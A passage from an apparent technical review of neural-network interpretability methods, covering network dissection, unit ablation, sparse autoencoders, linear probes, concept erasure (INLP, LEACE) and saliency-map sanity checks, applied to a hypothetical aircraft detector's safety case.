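Such a score is still well above chance. If a unit's active region fell at random, covering 0.5% of the pixels, its expected IoU would be about 0.005 at most, whatever the concept. But each unit's score is the highest from more than a thousand comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off doesn't change how networks rank. A certifier, however, cares about particular units, and whether a unit near the cut-off gets a name depends on where the cut-off is set.

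Because the active region has a fixed size, the method can also miss concepts that fill much more or much less of the image than that region does. If sky fills 20% of the pixels in the company's pictures, a unit that is active on 0.5% of them can't score more than roughly 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if it responds only to sky. That is below the 0.04 needed for a name. A concept that fills less than about 0.02% of the pixels can't reach 0.04 either, and in a high-definition frame that means an aircraft smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels. For this detector, the method as published could miss both sky, the concept the company worries about, and aircraft, the one it cares about most.

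The IoU formula itself seems fairly sound. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring such labels by checking whether the score falls when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. IoU was one of only five that passed both checks, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. In their example, a unit responds to all pets and nothing else. A common method counts how many of the pictures that activate the unit most fit the label, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

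A unit with a low IoU can still be a fairly useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an "airplane" unit with an IoU of 0.09 in a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes. When used alone to separate aeroplanes from everything else in another dataset, ImageNet, the unit had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and on other pictures) of 85.6%.

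That is worse than it sounds, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the unit were wrong equally often on pictures with and without aeroplanes, and the classes were of equal size, only about one in 85 of the pictures that activated it would show an aeroplane. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found the same weakness more generally. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, they reported poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates for units that network dissection had identified as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

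### How many units earn a name

Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check their labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, people could find a meaning for 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of those 194, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, 57 units had a recognisable meaning, and raters accepted the automatic label for only 37% of them.

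The 2020 study used a slightly different procedure, with 1,825 concepts and a threshold at the top 1% of activations. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 93 concepts (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours), and some concepts matched several units.

In the 2017 study, ResNet's units matched the most distinct concepts, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. However, Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units score above 0.04 with any concept, while as many as 37 units share the label "airplane". This leaves many units without a name and many others with a name that isn't unique.

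Some names are also misleading. One GoogLeNet unit with an IoU of 0.144 responds to jets, but also to white ellipsoids. The method labelled one AlexNet unit "chequered", but people saw windows. If Broden has no word for what a unit responds to, the unit gets a low score or the name of something similar.

### Rotating a layer

With so many concepts to choose from, one might suspect that almost any mixture of units would match something. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. In a toy layer with a "wheel" unit and a "grass" unit, a rotation could replace them with

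- unit 1 = 0.8 × wheel + 0.6 × grass
- unit 2 = −0.6 × wheel + 0.8 × grass

Mixing two units by a rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo the mixing, but neither new unit matches a single concept well. "Network Dissection" applies a random rotation Q to all 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If f is the network up to that layer and g is the rest, the rotated layer is r = Qf(x), and g(Qᵀr) gives the same output as the original network for every picture.

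Random directions matched 80% fewer different concepts than the units did, although both were tested against the same list. So the labels do reflect something about the units that training produced.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that a network could learn from a rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

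Two networks can give identical answers to every input and have very different lists of named units. If a detector had a clear "sky" unit, a rotation could remove it from the list and leave the detector exactly as dependent on the sky as before. A certifier therefore can't conclude from a missing sky unit that the detector doesn't rely on the sky. Ordinary training choices may have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concepts matched by units in AlexNet, although accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without.

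### Switching units off

Even a unit with a high IoU may contribute nothing to the network's answer. Freiesleben argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. IoU is evidence only for the first condition, so network dissection by itself supports only a presence claim.

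The second condition calls for an intervention. In an ablation study, researchers force a unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network alone and measure how much accuracy falls. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* to find out whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

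selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the unit (0.095). In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The researchers note that they studied selectivity for whole classes and not for features such as wheels.

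Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage to particular classes. When they removed a "bed" unit from an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a "waterfall" unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50%. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed, lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class.

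With 365 classes, the worst drop will look large partly by chance. The researchers therefore also removed random directions from the layer, and the worst drops were smaller. A unit's IoU predicted the worst drop from removing it, but less well than its class selectivity did.

Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. By his reading, removing a unit reduces recognition of a class by about 8% on average, and he expects that removing all 37 "airplane" units from ResNet would only slightly harm its recognition of aeroplanes. He reports no test of this, and the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues suggests that removing a group of units can do a lot of harm. They ranked the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for telling ski resorts from other places, a task on which guessing is right 50% of the time.

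| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not stated |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important units for a class also hurt the other classes tested this way, lowering each one's accuracy to 53.0% on average. The researchers ranked the units on training pictures and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking did not just reflect noise in the test pictures.

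This is good evidence that a few units carry most of the information about a class. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them did and looked at their labels only afterwards. To support the labels, the company would have to list every unit labelled "wing" before the test, remove them together, and show that detection worsens more than when it removes equally active units with other labels.

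Removing one unit at a time can also understate a concept's importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain in *Selectivity considered harmful* that several units may carry the same information, so the others compensate when one is removed. They avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training, which raised accuracy by over 2% in ResNet18. In ResNet20, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a follow-up study found that reducing selectivity also made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the input.

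So a network can work well without class-selective units. This is consistent with the ski-resort result, because a particular trained network may still rely on the selective units it has. In a safety argument, though, a lack of clearly named units can't count as a defect, nor can their presence count as a sign of quality.

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the unit's output. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. A developer should choose the replacement value in advance and report it.

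### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are the wrong things to name if a network spreads a concept over many units or uses one unit for several concepts. Researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated patterns polysemantic. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network trained to recover those directions.

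An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and b. Each entry in z is a feature with its own direction in the layer, so the decoder might rebuild an activation as 0.7 times direction 12 plus 0.2 times direction 305, plus a constant. Training minimises

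loss = mean squared error(x̂, x) + λ · mean(|z|)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

An SAE doesn't need a list of concepts supplied in advance, as TCAV and network dissection do, so it could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Someone still has to look at the features afterwards and name them, and those names can be wrong even when the SAE reconstructs the network's activations accurately. Researchers have also tried SAEs on networks with random weights.

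### An SAE on aircraft photographs

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the method to a subject close to that of the invented detector. It used 10,000 photographs, cropped to the aircraft, of 70 aircraft families such as the Boeing 737 and the Dash 8. A ConvNeXt-Tiny network trained to name the family was right for 92.2% of the test pictures.

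Its last feature stage divides each picture into a 7 × 7 grid and produces 768 numbers for each of the 49 patches. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these lists of numbers. The SAE reproduced 99.78% of the variance in the test activations, so it lost little of the layer's information.

To find features worth naming, Sharma collected the 50 test patches that activated each feature most, then inspected the patches for the 100 features with the strongest responses by eye. Sharma then ran two experiments on eight features that were easy to interpret. The first blurred the 3 × 3 block of patches around where the feature was most active. The second set the feature to zero in all 49 patches and let the network finish computing. The last two columns below show how far the network's raw score for the correct family fell.

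| What the feature mostly responds to | Most common family in its top 50 patches | Drop after blurring | Drop after removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | A330, 36% | 5.85 | 0.012 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 4.77 | 0.081 |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 4.30 | 0.073 |
| Landing gear strut, fuselage and engine areas | Dash 8, 100% | 5.64 | 0.151 |
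| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 4.22 | 0.038 |
| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82, 98% | 2.69 | 0.121 |
| Wing and engine areas | Boeing 747, 100% | 4.63 | 0.237 |
| Windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 3.93 | 0.074 |

Blurring the block lowered the score by 4.50 on average and changed the predicted family in 22% of cases. Blurring a random block in the same picture lowered the score by 1.07 on average and changed the predicted family in 4.5% of cases. When Sharma blurred only the most active patch, the predicted family changed in 1.5% of cases.

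Removing the feature itself had hardly any effect. The average drop was 0.098, about a fiftieth of the drop from blurring, and the predicted family never changed. Sharma concludes that the features point to regions the network relies on, but that the network's evidence is spread over many features and places. If so, removing one feature at a time would understate how much the broader concept matters, as removing one unit at a time does.

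The controls are also weaker than they look. The pictures are rectangular crops, so a random block may contain a good deal of sky or runway. Blurring part of the aircraft could do more damage than blurring such a block, even if the SAE had not selected that part. Blurring another part of the same aircraft would be a fairer comparison. Removing a random feature had an effect close to zero, but most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive in any given picture, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

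The names are also approximate. Sharma reports that none of the eight features responds cleanly to a single aircraft part, and the "landing gear" feature is sometimes active on engines. The 50 patches that activate this feature most strongly all show Boeing 737s, so "Boeing 737" might be an equally good name. The labels are also based only on the most strongly activating patches, the kind of evidence that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks.

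Sharma studied one network, one layer and one SAE, and chose the eight features by hand. All eight concern parts of aircraft, and the experiments did not test whether other features respond to the background. The blurring results give some support to the shape part of the company's claim about shape and sky, at least in a network that sorts close-up photographs. To test the part about sky, the company would have to search the remaining features for ones that respond to background, remove them as a group, and then change the skies in the pictures, in case the SAE had missed any such features.

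## Probes: when reading a concept does not show that it is used

The company with the aircraft detector can test whether a layer contains information about the sky by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. The CAVs in TCAV come from linear probes, so most of the problems below affect them too. Many of the experiments used language models, but the same reasoning applies to image models.

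### Training and scoring

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) probed an image classifier for the concept "snake". They trained a linear probe on one layer's activations for 4,374 pictures, half of them showing snakes, and measured its accuracy on 170 others. They treated high accuracy as evidence that the network had learned the concept.

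A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In one test in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right 93.5% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 86.1% of the time.

A successful probe may also have computed the concept itself instead of reading it from the layer. A photograph's raw pixels contain all of its information about wings, and a powerful enough classifier trained on pixels would find them. When a powerful probe finds wings in a layer, the layer may have done little more than preserve the information in the pixels.

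### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. They define

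selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. Shrinking that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with accuracy on real parts of speech at 97.2%. Dropout, a common way to restrain such probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

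Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's sky probe is right for 92% of frames from a collection of video flights. As a control, an analyst labels each flight "yes" or "no" at random, gives every frame its flight's label, and retrains the probe. If the probe now scores 85%, its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 7 points. A probe of this type could do almost as well by recognising flights as by detecting sky, so the 92% is weak evidence about what the layer represents. This result doesn't prove that the original probe memorised flights, but the analyst could check by testing it on flights left out of its training, where memorising wouldn't help.

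Selectivity has no natural pass mark, and it depends on how the analyst builds the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" only one tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb, and so rewards pure memorising in a way that real language does not. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe ranked worst on selectivity but best on another test.

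Researchers still use such controls, sometimes to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes 50 probes that might have succeeded just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes beat this control. For the detector, a comparable control might shuffle labels among frames with the same brightness.

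### Information the task does not need

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is in the layer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks hold information that is useless for their task in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help. Probes could still tell past from present in 78–83% of new sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text, the figure was 80–83%.

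Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers representing each word that earlier training on other text had produced. When the researchers started from random embeddings, the probes scored only 61–63% on the past-tense networks. Companies often build image detectors on networks already trained on general photographs, and such a detector could similarly contain information about sky from that earlier training.

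Inherited embeddings don't fully explain why probes detect unused information. In an artificial task, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings made of "a" and "b". Half the strings also had a "c" inserted at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this noise without getting worse at the task.

These experiments show that a network can encode a property that didn't help with its training task. They don't quite show that the property has no effect on the output, because a network trained only on past-tense text might behave differently on present-tense text.

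### Erasing a property

Elazar and colleagues test whether a network uses a property by removing the property and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. They call this amnesic probing. They applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words, by removing properties from the activations that feed its final word-prediction step.

The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe for the property. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, INLP replaces each list of activations h with

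h′ = h − (w · h) w

For h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w · h is 2, so h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score w · h′ is now zero, as it is for every other input. INLP then trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer.

Removing anything from a layer may harm the model, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

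| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
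| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The phrase-boundary result is the clearest reason for caution about probes. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. The reported correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was also close to zero, but this is weak evidence because it covers only six properties.

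They conclude that BERT uses the other four properties. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because the test removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing random ones did almost as much damage. The results for parts of speech are more convincing.

Even the phrase-boundary result depends on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict. In the table, it could. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than removing random directions did. Anyone who concluded from the visible-word test that BERT does not use phrase boundaries would have missed this small effect.

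### When the probe finds the wrong direction

Amnesic probing works only if the probe's direction represents the concept alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can fail even when the layer keeps the concept and the main task in separate features, and the concept's features are enough to label every example correctly. A linear probe then cannot gain accuracy from the task's features, but they prove that it will still use them if those features also predict the concept among the examples that are hardest to classify.

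This is because many classifiers can be perfectly accurate, and training has to select one. Common methods tend towards the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. For example, a hypothetical layer could have one unit for sky and one for aircraft, with two possible probes for sky. Each probe classifies an input as sky when its score is positive.

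| Picture | Sky unit | Aircraft unit | Score using the sky unit only | Score using both units equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in a hazy sky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Empty, bright blue sky | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Pale cliff | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Aircraft in front of a dark forest | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both probes label all four pictures correctly. The probe that uses only the sky unit has a margin of 1, and the mixed probe has a margin of 1.41. Training therefore selects the mixed probe, even though aircraft are no more common in the pictures with sky than in those without.

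Suppose the detector uses only the aircraft unit, and the company erases "sky" along the mixed probe's direction. The aircraft unit's value becomes (aircraft − sky)/2, which is 2 for the aircraft in front of the forest and 0 for the one in the haze. The detector can no longer recognise the aircraft in the haze, and its output now depends on the sky. The company would see performance fall and wrongly conclude that the original detector had been using the sky. Removing random directions as a control wouldn't expose the mistake, because random directions have no special connection with aircraft.

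Kumar and colleagues prove that further rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy everything in the layer. They also tested the method on real text. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, a task in which words like "no" and "never" often accompany contradiction. They trained it not to use these negation words, so erasing negation should have changed nothing. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data that INLP used, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

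Stopping the erasure early does not make it safe. In an artificial dataset, the concept was sentence length, and its label matched the task label 80% of the time. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the erasure.

An alternative called adversarial removal trains a network to do its task while making a probe fail to detect the concept. It reduced the network's reliance on negation without eliminating it, and hardly helped on the other three datasets. It also made a classifier that had not used negation start using it.

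The proofs assume a frozen layer and neatly separated features, but the experiments on real text did not need those assumptions. Their main lesson for a certifier is that a drop in performance after erasure can be a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues recommend running any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, and checking that it doesn't start to use it. They also propose a score that needs no probe:

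spuriousness = | 1 − (accuracy on mismatched cases) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on those cases) |

For the detector, the mismatched cases are aircraft without sky and sky without aircraft. If the detector classifies 60% of them correctly, and a detector trained only on pictures without sky classifies 90% correctly, the score is 1 − 60/90, or about 0.33.

### Better training data for probes

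Simpler probes are less able to memorise, but they don't solve this problem, because the proof is about linear probes. Changing the examples helps more. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained linear probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses' using the activations of two language models. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. More than 60 of the 70 ordinary probes for each model were about equally accurate. Klein then had a language model rewrite the biographies to change only the person's gender. This moved the probes' scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the probe.

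When gender and occupation were independent in the training data, the average shift for the most accurate probes was at most 8% of the gap. When such data aren't available, it also helps to choose the probe that does best on mismatched cases, here male nurses and female surgeons. For one of the models, this reduced the shift from 22% to 13% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Training on independent examples fixed the problem less completely for restaurant reviews, where the probes were meant to rate the service and Klein changed the reviewer's opinion of the food. Some of the most accurate probes still shifted by up to 28% of the gap. Klein's method also covers only the unwanted attributes that someone thinks to name, which limits its use for probes meant to detect something as broad as deception in a language model.

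Accuracy is also an unreliable guide in vision models. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts on the image classifier ResNet-50. For a concept such as "horse", they collected pictures without horses that the probe had misclassified as horses, then trained a second probe with those pictures in place of the real horse pictures. The second set of probes was trained without any examples of the concepts, yet averaged 74% on the normal test, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

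Some of this agreement arises because the researchers used the original probes to choose the pictures. A picture that wrongly triggers a horse probe may also share real features with horses, such as legs and fur. Still, an assessor who saw only an accuracy of 74% couldn't tell that the training set contained no horses. The researchers suggest testing whether a probe responds to the right part of the picture. Many of their probes for "building" responded to the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates that a photograph was taken outdoors.

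Probes don't always mix concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes on two language models detected their own concepts almost perfectly and performed at chance on unrelated ones. The company would have to show whether its own probe mixes concepts.

### Changing a property instead of deleting it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that the trouble lies mainly with deletion. They gave BERT sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it has to choose "locks" over "lock", and altered the activations that record whether the subject is singular or plural. They scored each method on completeness (how fully it changed the intended property) and selectivity (how little it changed another property, here the number of a nearby noun such as "keys"). This is a different selectivity from Hewitt and Liang's. The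 overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

In BERT's last layer, INLP, which deletes a concept from the activations, scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but moves the activations to the concept's opposite value, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83. One explanation is that switching a subject from singular to plural corresponds to a real sentence, such as one about "boys". No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so deleting number may push the network into a state that no input would produce.

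Canby and colleagues also object that earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, studied only linear deletion, and asked whether a model could be retrained to use an erased property rather than whether it already used it. The first objection is fair for INLP. The second seems not to apply to Kumar and colleagues' main INLP experiments, in which the classifier stayed frozen.

No method was reliable in every layer. The scores also come from other probes, although the researchers trained those on separate data in which the two properties were independent. The study covers one small model and two grammatical properties, so its figures don't transfer to an image detector, but the principle still applies. Changing a blue sky to a grey one is a better-defined test than removing "sky" from the network.

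### Erasure with a guarantee

A more precise eraser can avoid some of INLP's damage. The proof in *LEACE* (2023) is that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when the activations have the same average for every value of the concept. The LEACE method makes those averages equal with the smallest possible change:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

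Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

In the four-picture example, the aircraft unit averages 0 both with and without sky, so LEACE would change only the sky unit. In the company's real pictures, however, aircraft and sky usually appear together. The aircraft unit's average would then differ between pictures with and without sky, and LEACE would have to change that unit too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this kind of global erasure with a constraint applied separately within each class of the main task. For the detector, the constraint would apply separately to pictures with aircraft and pictures without.

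The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. When the LEACE researchers repeated amnesic probing for parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from a layer of BERT and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so an engineer looking for where BERT uses part-of-speech information would focus on a different layer depending on the method.

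The researchers also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses information linked to parts of speech. An older erasure method, SAL, raised the error to 3.24, which they attribute to extra damage.

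The guarantee has gaps that matter when claiming a concept is absent. Suppose that after erasure, the value along one direction is 0 for every picture without sky. For pictures with sky, it is +1 in 75% of cases and −3 in the rest. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds for this direction. But a picture with sky scores higher than one without it 75% of the time, and a probe that squares the value can identify every picture with sky. The later layers of a neural network are also nonlinear, so they might use the remaining information.

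*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, have since offered a guarantee against nonlinear probes. The guarantee requires that the erased activations be fully independent of the concept and that the method reconstruct the original activations perfectly. A developer would have to show how close a real system comes to these conditions.

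### Using a probe in the detector's safety case

If the company uses a probe result to support a presence claim, it should report the baseline, the result of a control task suited to its data, and the accuracy on mismatched cases such as aircraft against hillsides. The probe should also be simple, because a powerful one may detect wings in almost any layer that preserves the picture.

A simple probe is the wrong choice for an absence claim. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. That follows only if the probe is at least as capable of extracting the information as the rest of the network is. So to argue that the detector ignores the sky, the company would need powerful probes to fail at every layer that feeds the output. At least one will probably succeed, because a detector has to distinguish aircraft from their background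 and networks keep information they don't need. The detector may still ignore the sky in that case, but only tests of the output can settle whether it does.

A claim that the detector uses aircraft shape also needs evidence from an intervention. If the company intervenes inside the network, it should report how completely the method changed the network's representation of shape, how much it changed the representation of sky, and how the same method affects a detector known to ignore shape. Editing the pictures avoids most of these difficulties, because the company can see what it has changed. For G3, the goal that the output depends on shape and not on sky, edited pictures would be the main evidence, and probes could help the company decide which edits to make.

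## Tests with a known answer: randomised networks and planted flaws

Measuring the error rate of a concept analysis requires networks whose inner workings researchers already know. To make them, researchers either replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, which leaves nothing learned for an explanation to find, or deliberately train a network to use a shortcut and check whether the explanation reveals it.

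### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried the first approach on image classifiers. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until every layer was random. After each step they compared the saliency map with the original. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network of the same design until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network did no better than guessing on new pictures, because the labels it learned were unrelated to what the pictures showed.

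They measured the similarity between maps in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. They calculated it with and without the signs that show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of edges.

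| Method | How it scores a pixel | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in the pixel on the output | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's activation maps, weighted by their effect on the output | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient, or an average of gradients, by the pixel's value | Signs scramble almost at once, but the object's outline stays visible | Signs change, but the outline stays visible |
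| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Map stays the same | Map changes somewhat but still highlights the object |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, also stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If the map stays the same when random weights replace the learned ones, it can depend only on the picture and the network's design. Such a map is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio in the weight-of-evidence formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the company shows an assessor a map that neatly outlines an aircraft's wings, and a detector with random weights produces the same outline, the map should not change the assessor's confidence in G3.

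These maps look convincing because they trace edges. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that involves no trained network, produces strikingly similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues explain the effect with a tiny network that applies one 3 × 3 filter w across the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

gradient(i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+m) · w(k, m), for k and m from −1 to 1

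where a is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it is not. In an even stretch of sky the same units are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. At the edge of an aircraft the pattern of active units changes and the edge shows up, with almost any filter. The researchers suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

### Weaknesses of the randomisation test

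A random network's map might also resemble the trained network's because both maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map could reasonably highlight the digit for either network. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they combined photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test. The ordinary gradient also passed.

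Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps. These show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not how reliably it works on such tasks. They still accept that a map that doesn't depend on the network is useless for explaining it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They blurred the 30 highest-rated regions in each map and measured how far the network's score fell. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the score more than blurring those chosen by the ordinary gradient, although guided backpropagation had done worse on the randomisation test. They trace this conflict to two causes.

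One is that noise scores well. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, which brings the factor close to zero. A method that returned random dots would therefore pass easily, and the gradient's good result may partly reflect how noisy its maps are.

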